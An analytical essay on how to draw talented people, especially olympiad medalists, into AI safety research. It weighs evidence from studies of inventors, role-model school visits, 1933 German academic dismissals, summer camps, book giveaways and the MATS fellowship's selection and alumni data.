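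Early exposure also has a limited effect on what happens later. *Why Are There So Few Female Inventors?* (Pudas, 2025) uses Finnish records and finds that differences in education and occupation explain about 54% of the gap in patenting between men and women. The remaining 46% is between men and women in the same occupations, and it persists after controlling for school grades and employer. Mothers patent much less after their first child. Childhood role models could plausibly reduce the first part of the gap by changing what girls study, but they would do little about the gap within occupations.

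### Exposure compared with pay

The same team then asked whether governments that want more inventions should cut taxes on inventors or expose more children to invention. In their model, people who have had no exposure never consider inventing. Those who have had some compare what they expect to earn as inventors, after tax, with a fixed wage elsewhere. Expected earnings rise with ability, so there is a threshold of ability above which people who know about the career choose it. Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *Do Tax Cuts Produce More Einsteins?*, derive two results:

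number of inventors = k × λ × (1 − τ)^β

total value of inventions = K × λ × (1 − τ)^(β − 1)

Here λ is the share of people with exposure, τ is the tax rate on inventors' earnings, and k and K are constants. The exponent β describes how unequal abilities are. When it is near 1, a few people are far above the rest. The paper uses 1.26 to match inventors' actual incomes, where the top 1% of inventors receive more than 22% of the total.

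A 40% tax then reduces the number of inventors by 48%, since 0.6^1.26 is about 0.52, but reduces the value of inventions by only about 12.5%. The people who drop out are those just above the threshold, who would have invented little of value. The stars still earn far more by inventing than by doing anything else, so they stay. By contrast, raising λ from 10% to 20% doubles both the number of inventors and the value of their inventions, because the newly exposed group contains the same proportion of stars as the group already exposed.

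These figures assume that people know their own ability when they choose. If success is mostly luck, a 40% tax reduces the value of inventions by 9.4% when people value each doubling of income equally, and by 70.5% when they value every dollar equally. In the first case, the tax falls mainly on people so rich that they hardly notice it.

Bell and colleagues say they have no direct evidence for the model's predictions about policy, but they offer an indirect check. If cost or discrimination kept women and poorer children out of invention, only the best of them would become inventors, and their patents should be better than average. But their patents are about as good as everyone else's, as we would expect if these groups mainly lacked exposure. This check assumes that ability has the same distribution in every group.

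The conclusion about pay does not apply well to AI safety. In the model, star inventors ignore taxes because their pay rises with the value of their work. But at a nonprofit with a flat pay scale, the best people give up the most pay. Suppose the nonprofit pays every researcher $300,000, and a frontier lab offers $400,000 to a good one and $3 million to an outstanding one. On the logarithmic scale used earlier, the lab's lead on pay is 0.29 for the good researcher and 2.30 for the outstanding one. Pay could then matter most for the stars, the reverse of the result for inventors.

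The case for exposure also depends on how many people lack it. If a tenth of olympiad students have come across AI safety, exposure could rise tenfold, but if nine in ten have, it can rise by only 11%. AI safety was obscure in 2012 and is in the news in 2026, so there must be less to gain now from telling people about it. There may still be a lot to gain from introducing them to someone who works on it, which is closer to what happened to the children in the patent data.

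### One-hour visits to French schools

Bell and colleagues had to infer the effect of exposure from patterns in who grew up where. Breda, Grenet and colleagues (2023), in *How Effective are Female Role Models in Steering Girls towards STEM?*, assigned exposure at random. The L'Oréal Foundation sends women scientists into French classrooms for an hour to encourage girls to consider careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). In the 2015–16 school year, principals at 98 high schools in the Paris region each picked several classes, and the researchers randomly chose half of those classes for a visit. The experiment covered 13,700 students in grade 10 and 5,751 in the science track of grade 12, the last year of school.

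Of the 56 visitors, 35 worked for L'Oréal and 21 were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. Each showed two three-minute videos about stereotypes of science, talked about her own career, and answered questions about things like her working day and salary. The study then checked where the students enrolled the following autumn.

| Group | Where they enrolled | Without a visit | Change after a visit |
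|---|---|---|---|
| Girls, grade 12 | Selective STEM programmes | 11.0% | +3.1 points |
| Girls, grade 12 | Male-dominated STEM programmes | 16.6% | +3.4 points |
| Girls, grade 12, above the median in maths | Selective STEM programmes | 19% | +6.5 points |
| Boys, grade 12 | Selective STEM programmes | 23.2% | +0.8 points, consistent with no effect |
| Girls, grade 10 | Science track in grade 11 | 35.5% | −0.2 points, consistent with no effect |

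With about fifteen girls to a class, the first result means the visits changed the choice of roughly one girl for every two classes. That is a large effect for a one-hour visit. It came almost entirely from girls who were good at maths and could get into the selective programmes. The estimate for these girls is imprecise, with a 95% range from about 2 to 11 points.

The visits improved girls' opinion of scientific jobs but did not make them like science more or do better in their final exams. Visits by L'Oréal employees raised grade 12 girls' enrolment in selective programmes by 5.4 percentage points, while visits by academic researchers had no detectable effect. The visitors were not randomly assigned to schools, so this comparison is less certain than the main result, but the difference remained after adjusting for differences between the schools and between the visitors. The employees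 were older, better paid and in permanent jobs, and girls who met them became much more likely to want a scientific career. Some visitors had extra slides about pay and employment. Their students were more likely to believe that science pays well, but Breda and colleagues found no sign that more of them enrolled.

One unwelcome effect of the visits was that more students agreed afterwards that women do not really like science. The visitors had stressed how few women work in it, and the students were apparently trying to explain the shortage. A speaker who dwells on how few people work in AI safety might likewise leave students thinking there is a good reason for it.

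The experiment measured the first year of university, not careers, and half of a science track is a much wider group than olympiad medalists. Given the result for boys, perhaps an hour with a role model changes the choices only of people who had not thought of a path as meant for them. If so, it would do little for a medalist who already expects to work in mathematics or computing. But AI safety was not an obvious path even for such students when people first tried to recruit them.

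### A recruiting plan and three summer camps

The attempt goes back at least to 2012, when Luke Muehlhauser published a plan to build a team that could design "Friendly AI", an AI whose goals would be safe for humanity. At the time, Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute, a small Californian nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He wanted team members who were trustworthy, altruistic, deeply worried about AI, and good enough at mathematics to win an IMO medal, because they would have to invent a lot of new mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, had already rejected a suggestion to recruit at companies like Google and IBM. He thought the professional skills he needed did not exist yet, so he looked for talent and speed of learning instead.

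In a companion post, *Reaching young math/compsci talent*, Muehlhauser listed what the institute could do if it had more money. It could sponsor and attend the IMO and a programming contest for high-school students. It could build a network of mathematically able people to hold prepared conversations with promising students, who would always have someone else to talk to next. It could also publish a list of open problems in Friendly AI, appealing to fit rather than moral concern, in the hope of attracting students who did not believe in the danger.

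Readers of the plan raised two sensible doubts. A young mathematician thought a new theory needs only a few people with original ideas, plus many ordinary mathematicians to work out the details, so recruiting only at medal level would be needlessly expensive. A science olympiad medalist pointed out that medals do not select for altruism, and reported that two former teammates were studying medicine to make money. Employers were also competing for these students. One IOI silver medalist had heard from employers many times, mostly trading firms and start-ups.

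Summer camps became the main way of meeting such students. The Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC), a free American camp for mathematically gifted high-school students, began in 2012 and teaches subjects such as probability and decision-making. Its organisers relied heavily on contest results to choose students. They thought contests produced fewer false positives than almost any other early sign of ability, and the instructors knew the contest community and were respected in it. The European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR) later ran a similar camp in Europe. In 2022 the Atlas Fellowship offered teenagers scholarships of up to $50,000 along with a summer programme.

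Much of the teaching at all three is about reasoning in general, so none is simply a recruiting drive for AI safety. But they give students time with people who do unusual work, which the inventors study suggests is important, and friends with similar interests. If an hour in a classroom can change what some girls study, a week or two at a camp could plausibly do more. But such camps would have impressive alumni just from selecting strong students, and no published study seems to compare their students with similar students who did not attend.

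### Two book giveaways

Books are much cheaper than camps. Two separate projects gave olympiad students copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long novel that Yudkowsky published free online between 2010 and 2015. Its Harry has read a lot of science and investigates magic by experiment. AI hardly appears in the book. Its supporters value it mainly because it makes some readers want to save the world and interests them in related ideas.

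The first project had a grant of about $28,000 in 2019 to give copies to winners at that year's European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad and at the 2020 IMO, which the pandemic then moved online. The organiser of the second project, the Russian one, thinks most of the grant should therefore have gone back to the funder, and doubts that the grant recipients could contact the students who did get books. The grant's description mentioned coordination with the Russian team, but the organiser denies there was any.

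The Russian project was much larger and did not use grant money for printing. A crowdfunding campaign paid for about 21,000 copies, each in three hardcover volumes, and most of the copies the team sent out went to backers. In December 2022 the team began sending sets to olympiad winners who asked for them. Many also received *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's survival, or *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book on controlling AI. The team collected contact details for about 1,500 current and former students who had won international or Russian olympiads in mathematics, computing, physics, biology or chemistry. More than 60 of them were IMO or IOI medalists.

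Delivery cost about $5 a set, so reaching all 1,500 cost roughly $7,500 on top of printing. The team did almost no follow-up. It sent one email about the Atlas Fellowship to some of the students who were still at school, and a couple of them became fellows. The organiser had no time to do more and asked for a Russian speaker who understood AI risk to take over the list. About 6,000 sets had yet to be distributed.

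Medalists disagreed about the project when the organiser described it on a forum. One IMO medalist thought olympiad winners were not an especially useful audience, and saw no value in giving the novel to potential safety researchers. Another said that reading it ten years earlier was part of the reason they had gone into AI safety, and found the plan extremely reasonable. The organiser claimed that nearly everyone of Russian origin in AI safety had got there because of the book. The organiser also said that an IOI gold medalist had recently been in touch while working through a technical safety course.

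Even if that claim is true, we don't know how many readers the book influenced. The students on the list had asked for their copies, and some had already read the novel online, so it probably changed them less than it would have changed a random medalist, if at all. The list itself may be more valuable than the book's effect on them. It names 1,500 people who have shown ability and an interest in related ideas, so they largely meet two of the conditions for entering the field. One person could write to all of them in a few weeks.

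### What people in the field say influenced them

The organiser's claim relies on asking people in the field how they got there, as do larger surveys. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025) ran two such surveys, in 2020 and 2023. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a March 2026 post, each asked a few hundred people who were working on global catastrophic risks, or seemed fairly likely to, what had influenced their careers. Respondents included employees of AI labs, staff of important technical and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers. The surveys were partly meant to judge the effects of the team's own grants.

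80,000 Hours cites the 60% figure from this research in favour of field-building. It accepts that the rise of large language models explains some of the field's growth, but doubts that the field would have grown nearly as much without active recruitment. That may well be right, but the surveys can't show whether it is, because although they include people likely to enter the field, they leave out those whom the same projects failed to interest.

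When a researcher names the novel, a camp and a course as influences, the people behind each one can claim credit for the whole career, and a funder who adds up the claims will count one person three times. People who have changed direction also look for a story about why, so they may name a book they loved at sixteen rather than a job advert. Even without the influence they name, some would have found the field a year later by another route.

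Asking non-entrants the same factual question would remove some of the error. Suppose that 60% of the olympiad medalists in AI safety had read the novel before they were twenty. The figure means little until we know how many other medalists had read it too. When only a small share of people enter a field,

relative chance of entering ≈ (readers ÷ non-readers among entrants) ÷ (readers ÷ non-readers among others).

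If 30% of the other medalists had read it, the result is (60 ÷ 40) ÷ (30 ÷ 70) = 3.5, meaning readers were 3.5 times as likely to enter as non-readers. If 60% of the others had read it, the result is 1, meaning readers were no more likely to enter than non-readers. In both cases, every entrant who read it might sincerely call it a major influence.

But without a random draw, even a ratio of 3.5 would not prove that the book had an effect, because teenagers who like that sort of novel may be more likely to worry about AI anyway.

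### A comparison that would measure the effect

The Russian list could be used for a good experiment on follow-up, if the students on it agreed. A researcher could pick half of the 1,500 at random and send each a personal email with a short account of AI risk, offering a call. The other 750 would get the same offer two years later. Any difference between the halves before then would be the effect of the email and the calls.

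A sensible first outcome to measure is whether people finish a course in AI safety within a year. If 10% of the second half did so unprompted, a study with 750 people in each group would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15%. An effect on jobs would be harder to detect. If 2% would work in AI safety anyway, a study of the same size could reliably detect only a rise to about 4.6%. The researchers would have to combine several countries' lists or wait for several years of new medalists.

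The researchers should also count how many people in each half take capabilities jobs, because an email that sent ten people into safety and thirty into capabilities work could do more harm than good. They should also check whether the effect varies with contest scores. The French visits worked mainly on the stronger students, and a similar pattern here would make outreach to medalists more attractive.

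Everybody on the list already has the novel, so testing the book would require new students. The team could offer its leftover sets to olympiad winners who had not read it and draw lots if too many wanted one. Some students who lost the draw would read it online, which would shrink the difference between the groups. Breda and colleagues had a mild version of this problem, because about 5% of the classes due for a visit never got one and 1% of the others got one by mistake. They compared the groups as the lottery had formed them and scaled up the difference to allow for the mix-ups. The same correction works for books as long as the lottery makes a real difference to who reads them.

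### Whether to persuade teenagers at all

Some people will object to this kind of outreach even if it works. A sixteen-year-old has little experience of work, may be flattered by the attention of clever adults, and is poorly placed to judge AI forecasts that experts disagree about. A novel can persuade readers because they admire its hero, without giving them an argument they can check. At a camp, students may spend days with instructors and friends who mostly agree with each other, and a $50,000 scholarship could make it awkward to disagree with them. The Russian organiser wrote of wanting to "alignment-pill" the medalists, which sounds more like instilling a belief than helping them form their own. If the belief turns out to be wrong, the student will have lost years of their career.

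The usual reply is that these students will hear from recruiters anyway, since trading firms already sponsor olympiads. L'Oréal sent staff into state schools, where they influenced girls more than the academic researchers did, and few people would call those visits sinister. If those worried about AI keep quiet, students will hear only from employers with a commercial interest. The Russian students also asked for the books, many of them are now adults, and reading one doesn't oblige them to do anything. If AI is as dangerous as many researchers believe, someone about to choose a career in it has good reason to want to know.

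This reply seems adequate for a book or an open talk, which a student can easily walk away from. It is weaker for large scholarships and for programmes that are vague about what their funders hope to achieve. Organisers could easily meet most of the objection by telling students and parents who is paying and why, inviting a speaker who thinks the risk is exaggerated, and not tying money to any choice of career. Doing so would also serve their own interests, because a student who hears the best counterarguments at sixteen is less likely to leave the field over them at twenty-five.

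## Doctoral supervisors: German mathematics students after the dismissals of 1933

A doctoral student works with one professor for several years. The supervisor suggests problems, criticises drafts, introduces the student to colleagues and writes letters that help the student get a first job. The supervisor's effect is hard to measure because students and supervisors choose each other. Strong students apply to famous professors, who can take the best applicants, so their students would have better careers than most even if the professors taught them nothing.

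A simple comparison has other faults too. Famous professors tend to work in departments with better facilities, which also help their students. Citations, the usual measure of a professor's quality, only roughly reflect what a student needs from a supervisor, and that kind of error tends to make the estimated effect too small. So the comparison could overstate or understate the effect of a good supervisor. A better comparison needs an event that changes the professors without changing the students.

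### The dismissals

On 7 April 1933, the Nazi government passed a law that removed Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service. One Jewish grandparent was enough for dismissal. The law at first exempted people who had held their posts since 1914, had fought at the front in the First World War or had lost a father or son in it, but many of them left anyway. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) used the dismissals to study 690 people who earned doctorates in mathematics in Germany before the Second World War.

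In 1933 and 1934, 41 of Germany's 224 mathematics professors lost their posts. The study counts anyone with the right to lecture as a professor. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 and the University of Berlin 5 of its 13, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody. The dismissed, who included Richard Courant and John von Neumann, were 18% of all professors but accounted for 47% of the profession's output, weighted by citations. Many posts then stayed empty for years, partly because the states did not want to pay both a dismissed professor's pension and a successor's salary.

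Average faculty quality rose in ten of the 18 departments that lost someone, because the people who left had weaker publication records than their colleagues. This helps to separate the effect of professors' quality from the effect of their number.

### The comparison and its results

To measure quality, Waldinger took each professor's papers in leading journals from 1925 to 1932, counted the citations they received over the next fifty years, and divided by the eight years of publications. A professor with two papers, cited ten times and six times, scores 2. A department's quality is the average score of its professors. Each professor's score is fixed by work from before the dismissals, so a department's quality changes only when people join or leave.

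The study compares changes over time, so it does not matter that Göttingen's students did better to begin with. Suppose the share of students who publish their dissertation in a top journal falls from 30% to 15% in the damaged departments and from 20% to 18% in the others. Judging by the other departments, two points of the fall would have happened anyway, which leaves 13. If the damaged departments lost one standard deviation of quality, the estimated effect of one standard deviation is 13 percentage points.

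Those figures are invented, and the real calculation also uses the size of each department's loss or gain:

outcome = b × faculty quality + c × students per professor + other terms

The other terms account for the student's sex and nationality, the year of the doctorate and lasting differences between departments. Waldinger first predicted quality and students per professor from the dismissals, then used the predictions in place of the actual values, so any improvement that came from a department hiring a star does not affect the estimate of b.

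| Outcome | Average for all students | Effect of one standard deviation more faculty quality |
|---|---|---|
| Published dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 points |
| Received any lifetime citations | 30% | +16 points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

Each effect is large, at a little more than half of the average. About 3% of the students received more than 100 citations, and a few such people could have produced the last result by themselves, but not the result for receiving any citations at all. The loss of numbers does not explain the damage either, as Waldinger told Times Higher Education in *A lesson from history* (2010).

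### What else could explain the results

The comparison works only if both groups of departments would have followed the same path without the dismissals. Waldinger reports that they had similar trends before 1933. Nazi policy towards students is less of a concern because the government applied it nationwide and the comparison is between departments. Jewish students were few, and leaving them out did not change the results.

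Students moving between universities seem a more serious problem. The average doctoral student had changed university once, and about 30% had done so at least twice. Someone who graduated in 1938 would typically have begun a dissertation around 1935, when it was well known what had happened to Göttingen. If the best students then went elsewhere, Göttingen's results would have fallen through selection alone, and the estimate would be too high.

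People who graduated in 1934 or 1935 are a cleaner group in this respect, since most had begun their dissertations before the dismissals. But they suffered a different harm, which was losing a supervisor partway through. Most of the dismissed professors emigrated quickly and could not keep supervising from abroad, and losing a good supervisor midway may be worse than never having had one. A candidate for a chair in Nazi Germany may also have been at a disadvantage simply because the person who knew their work best was a Jewish exile.

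In a companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger found that the quality of their local colleagues did not affect professors' output, although the quality of their co-authors did. This suggests that the dismissals did not harm students just by making these departments miserable places to work, because then the professors who stayed should have published less too. According to Clarivate's *Web of Science Backfiles Illuminate a Dark Past*, Waldinger had expected local losses to matter to professors. The likely reason they mattered only to students is that a professor has colleagues in other cities, while a student may know hardly anyone outside the department.

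The study measures whole departments, not individual supervisors. Some of Göttingen's benefit may have come from its seminars, or from other professors who read a draft. The data also cover only people who finished, so they omit students who gave up when a supervisor left. The results are therefore good evidence that the researchers around a doctoral student matter a great deal, but weaker evidence about any one supervisor.

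### Quality and direction

Becoming a professor depends on both research ability and choice, and a supervisor can influence both. About half of the students in Waldinger's study also took a schoolteacher's diploma, 61% in the lower-ranked departments and 42% in the top ten. A Göttingen student might have become a professor because Göttingen taught more mathematics, or because people there took an academic career for granted.

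In AI the two effects can have very different results. Suppose a student has a 10% chance of doing safety work and a 90% chance of doing capabilities work, and would produce one unit of work in either. The student's expected output is 0.1 units of safety work and 0.9 of capabilities work. A supervisor who makes the student 50% more productive, without changing their plans, raises these to 0.15 and 1.35. If the supervisor instead raises the chance of safety work to 40% and leaves productivity unchanged, the figures become 0.4 and 0.6.

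Research on scientists' careers provides more evidence about quality. In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) compared researchers whose mentors later won a scientific prize with similar researchers whose mentors did not. The first group was two to four times as likely to win prizes, to enter the US National Academy of Sciences or to become "superstars". Uzzi told Chemistry World that a superstar had to win a prize, enter the Academy and rank in the top quarter of their field for citations.

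These multiples probably overstate the effect of mentors. Matching can adjust only for recorded differences, and a good professor may see promise in an applicant that no database captures. The Academy also elects its own members, so a mentor who belongs to it can help a former student directly.

Ma and colleagues also found that protégés did best when they worked on their own topics and wrote only a small fraction of their papers with their mentors. Uzzi argues in Kellogg Insight that mentors pass on tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down, and that students have to use it to do something new. Or the most able students may be the ones who find their own problems. Either way, students can apparently learn how to do research from a mentor without adopting the mentor's subject.

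Supervisors' influence on their students' direction is harder to establish, because students may pick a supervisor who already shares their aims. Liu, Stuart and Azoulay (2017) found a partial way round this in *Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching*, which examined whether young biomedical scientists take up patenting from their postdoctoral advisers. People choose each other for a few characteristics but then spend years exposed to the others as well. Oral histories and career data indicated that these scientists chose advisers mainly for their research topic and location, not their attitude to patents, so whether an adviser patented was close to accidental from the young scientist's point of view.

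To adjust for the choice of adviser, the study used each scientist's background to estimate how likely they were to end up with an adviser who patented, then compared scientists with similar chances. A separate method tried to correct for factors missing from the data. After these adjustments, scientists whose advisers patented were still more likely to patent themselves.

One experiment also tested whether mentors affect the direction of a career, though in a university class on entrepreneurship rather than a doctorate. In *Social Influence in Career Choice*, Eesley and Wang randomly assigned students to mentors who were entrepreneurs or mentors who were not. Students with entrepreneur mentors were more likely to choose entrepreneurial careers, particularly by joining young companies. The effect was strongest for students whose parents were not entrepreneurs, which fits the idea that contact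 with entrepreneurs matters most to people who have had little of it. But everyone in the class had presumably shown some interest in starting companies, so the experiment doesn't show that a mentor could persuade someone who had none.

### Doctorates in AI safety

Liu and colleagues' approach fails when students choose a professor because of a shared aim, as students who join a professor known for AI safety usually do. It would work better for students who chose their professor for another reason. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal, turned publicly to AI risk in 2023, when his group was full of students who had come to learn deep learning. If more of them later went into safety than students of similar professors who did not turn to AI risk, that would be decent evidence that supervisors influence the direction of their students' work.

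It is hard to say how many professors supervise safety doctorates, because the usual headcounts of the field omit many university researchers and any new count would depend heavily on definitions. For example, a professor of machine learning with eight students, one of whom studies deception in language models, could count as one safety supervisor, an eighth of one, or none.

The students' later careers are known only case by case. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, whose doctoral supervisors at Berkeley included Stuart Russell, now leads an alignment group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Paul Christiano, an IMO silver medalist, wrote a doctorate in theoretical computer science at Berkeley and then led alignment research at OpenAI. So people reach safety research both with and without a supervisor who works on it, but two well-known careers cannot show which is more common, or what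 either person would have done with a different supervisor.

University supervision may still be a large part of the field's training, even if it reaches few people. If 50 professors (a guess) each took one safety student a year for a five-year doctorate, each year's intake would receive 250 years of supervised work in total. The roughly 2,000 people expected in research fellowships in 2026 would receive 500 years if each fellowship lasted three months. Counting people alone would therefore understate what universities contribute.

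For a student already committed to safety, the German results favour a strong group, even one in a neighbouring subject, over a weak group with "safety" in its name, since the student can specialise later. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied 18,856 biomedical researchers and found that postdoctoral mentors mattered more to their success than doctoral ones. Some of that difference must come from selection, because a postdoctoral mentor can judge an applicant by several years of research. The supervisor's interests matter more for an undecided student, and a funder who wants to change what people work on should care most about those students.

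Waldinger's later work suggests that universities should also be careful about whom they hire first. Departments that lost scientists in the 1930s were still doing worse fifty years later, and the quality of new appointments fell sharply after their best scientists had left. Waldinger thinks the remaining staff may no longer have been able to recognise good candidates, or good candidates may no longer have wanted to come. A university starting a safety group from nothing might face both problems. Waldinger also found that losing 10% of a department's scientists reduced its output four times as much as losing 10% of its physical capital to bombing, though this may be a poor guide to AI, where experiments need a lot of computing power.

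### Chinese medalists in Kaiming He's group

A recent report about olympiad medalists seems to show a supervisor's influence directly. Kaiming He, a computer vision researcher best known for a design that made very deep neural networks practical to train, joined MIT in 2024. According to xquant's summary of a post by the writer Semona0X, a large number of Chinese medalists then began joining He's group. The summary gives no figures.

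Even a large number would not show that He drew anyone into AI, because the medalists might otherwise have joined another AI group at MIT or Stanford. MIT already attracts many olympiad medalists, so almost any popular new group there would contain several. With many applicants to choose from, He may also favor medalists, and once two or three have joined, their friends from the olympiad team have a reason to follow. Interest in AI was also rising everywhere in 2024. Like the surveys of medalists' employers, the report does not separate capabilities work from safety work.

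Arrivals can change what people work on. According to a study described by Clarivate, American patents rose by 31% in the fields that German chemists brought with them when they fled to the United States, apparently because the chemists attracted new people. A similar study of He's move would count the medalists starting AI doctorates at MIT and at comparable universities, before and after 2024. If MIT gained ten and the others lost ten, the move only shifted people between AI groups. It would be most useful to follow medalists who had accepted a place at MIT before the move became public, because He's move cannot have been their reason for going there.

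## MATS: a mentored fellowship for new safety researchers

MATS, a fellowship that started in the winter of 2021–22, tries to give new AI safety researchers in about three months some of the guidance that a doctoral student may get from a supervisor over five years. It pairs them with experienced researchers, pays them while they do a project, and introduces them to people who might hire them. MATS publishes more about its applicants and alumni than most similar programmes, but almost all of the evidence comes from MATS itself.

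### How the fellowship works

MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a cohort of 120 fellows and 100 mentors, with most fellows in Berkeley and others in London. The mentors work at places such as Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. Each fellow joins a "stream", a group with a shared research agenda and one or more mentors. One large stream opens with a session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood and elsewhere pitch projects. Its fellows try out projects for about a week, then work with whoever proposed the one they end up on.

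Mentors meet fellows for at least an hour a week and answer messages in between. MATS also employs research managers, who see most fellows weekly to talk about strategy and help when a project gets stuck. After the main programme, fellows can apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months. MATS has recently accepted about 80% of extension applicants.

For summer 2026, MATS offered a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget, plus housing, meals and travel. It also said that about 75% of fellows continue into the extension, so nearly all of them probably apply for it. For the winter 2027 cohort, MATS raised the stipend to $6,400 a month, or about $19,200 in total, and the computing budget to as much as $16,000 a month for technical projects.

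### How MATS chose among 2,203 applicants

MATS (2026), a website of 31 analyses, covers the selection process in unusual detail. The site is unsigned but almost certainly MATS's own work, because it uses MATS's internal application records and credits a "Sanyu" with re-running part of the data. *Sanyu Rajakumar*, a MATS staff page, identifies him as the programme manager who runs applications. Remarks about saving caveats to "project memory" suggest that an AI agent wrote at least some of the site. The tables are more reliable than the summaries, several of which contradict them, possibly because of the AI's involvement.

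MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these counts for summer 2026:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a test, an interview or other interest from a mentor | 519 | 23.6% |
| Made at least one mentor's ranking | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

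A language model first rejected only the clearly unsuitable applications. A language model then graded the rest against a rubric, which cut the pool by more than half. Mentors chose from the remaining applicants, and the 63 people they ranked but did not choose went on a waiting list.

Most applicants chose the "empirical" track, which runs experiments on models. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* sets out how the rubric scored them:

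score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

MATS also multiplied the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the chosen streams, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area and by 0.60 if it was distant.

Mathematics therefore made up only 7% of the total. Suppose an olympiad medalist with a doctorate in pure mathematics gets 90 out of 100 for research, 40 for machine-learning engineering, 60 for software, 100 for mathematics and 70 for soft skills. If the research counts as distant, the medalist's total is about 58. A machine-learning graduate who gets 70 for directly relevant research, and 80, 70, 60 and 70 for the other skills in the same order, totals about 71. Without the relevance penalty, the mathematician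 would be ahead with about 76.

The penalty is reasonable if a project has to produce results in twelve weeks, since someone who already knows the tools can start at once. But it could turn away people who would be better researchers three years later. Mathematicians can apply instead to the theory track, where the Alignment Research Center, for example, wants a strong mathematical background. The weights also may not match what mentors look for. When MATS compared the scores with mentors' rankings, the machine-learning engineering score did not help predict whom they ranked, although interpretability mentors did seem to value mathematics.

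### Which applicants did well

MATS can check its choice of fellows against the ratings mentors give them during the programme. Mentors rate domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. These ratings mostly reflect an overall impression, since a single common factor explains 60% to 70% of the variation across the four.

The clearest result came from a coding test. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* covers the three cohorts before summer 2026. In random pairs of one successful and one unsuccessful applicant, the successful one had the higher score 70% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But among the fellows, the correlations between coding scores and mentors' ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02, all consistent with zero given the 57 to 71 fellows in each cohort.

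The test may still have been useful. Most fellows had done fairly well on it, so any benefit of a good score over a terrible one wouldn't show up among them. Fellows with higher coding scores also got somewhat lower ratings for commitment in all three cohorts, with correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14. Good programmers may care less about safety, but selection alone could produce the same pattern, because applicants with weak coding scores needed some other strength to get in, which may have been obvious commitment.

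MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined the test with education, counts of skills and, for the later two cohorts, reviewers' scores. In its table, these measures together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the three cohorts, although the site's summary gives a figure below 25% for all three. The table's percentages overstate how well the measures predict ratings, because even irrelevant measures explain some of the variation in a small sample. Five irrelevant measures would explain about 9% on average in the first cohort, so the 8% there is no better than chance. Nine would explain about 14% and 17% in the other two.

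Human reviewers did a little better than chance. They scored applicants on research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on safety. In MATS's *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, these four scores alone explained 16% of the variation in one cohort and 18% in another, compared with 5% and 7% expected by chance. A language model's counts of the skills on each CV explained only 5% and 6%, though these counts were a simplified version of the rubric MATS used in 2026.

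MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* found that the number of kinds of prior safety engagement, such as courses or programmes, was barely better than chance at predicting whom mentors ranked in 2026. Years of engagement were only slightly better. A question that asked applicants to order AI risks by importance predicted rankings better. Mentors ranked 15% of the fifth of applicants whose answers were closest to a reference ordering, and 4% of the fifth furthest from it. The question predicts who got in, not who did well afterwards, and an applicant could learn the expected order by reading a few blog posts.

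References show a similar pattern. MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that fellows with a referee from a safety organisation had an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the others. Fellows with a referee from academic AI research averaged 7.18, compared with 7.67 for those without one. Having a safety referee did not help predict ratings once reviewers' scores were taken into account.

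So neither general ability, as far as a coding test measures it, nor prior engagement with safety was a good predictor by itself. Reviewers who considered what someone had already done, along with their motivation, predicted mentors' ratings best, though still not well. None of the analyses included olympiad medals.

### Where alumni went

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, the last of which was in summer 2023, and 72 (46%) replied. Of these, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or control (ways to use a model safely even if it has bad goals). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, which can mean anything from a well-funded project to a gap between jobs.

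The 78% in alignment work is 56 of the 72 alumni who replied. Another 85 didn't reply. If none of them were in alignment work, the share of all 157 alumni would be 36%, and if all of them were, it would be 90%. Neither extreme is likely. People who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it, so non-respondents may be less likely than respondents to be in alignment work. If they were half as likely, the overall share would be about 57%.

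One respondent (1.4%) reported working on capabilities. MATS first published a figure of 7%, or five people, but corrected it because two of the five had not finished the programme in the period covered and two others had replied only in September 2024, after the main data collection. Counting the late replies would give three out of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS considers that figure misleading because several other alumni also replied late. Between 0.6% and 55% of all alumni could have been working on capabilities, depending on what the non-respondents were doing.

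A second survey in late 2025 had 123 respondents, and MATS analysed 106 of them. The site's summary gives the share of alumni at safety organisations as 50% to 80% or more, but its table shows 83% to 100% in every cohort, or about 101 of the 106. The same table has about 86 of the 106 at frontier labs, so at least 81 people would have to be in both categories. Perhaps respondents could tick several boxes, or the analysis misread the answers. Either way, these figures can't show how alumni divide between labs and other safety employers. Successful alumni were also more likely to reply, according to the site.

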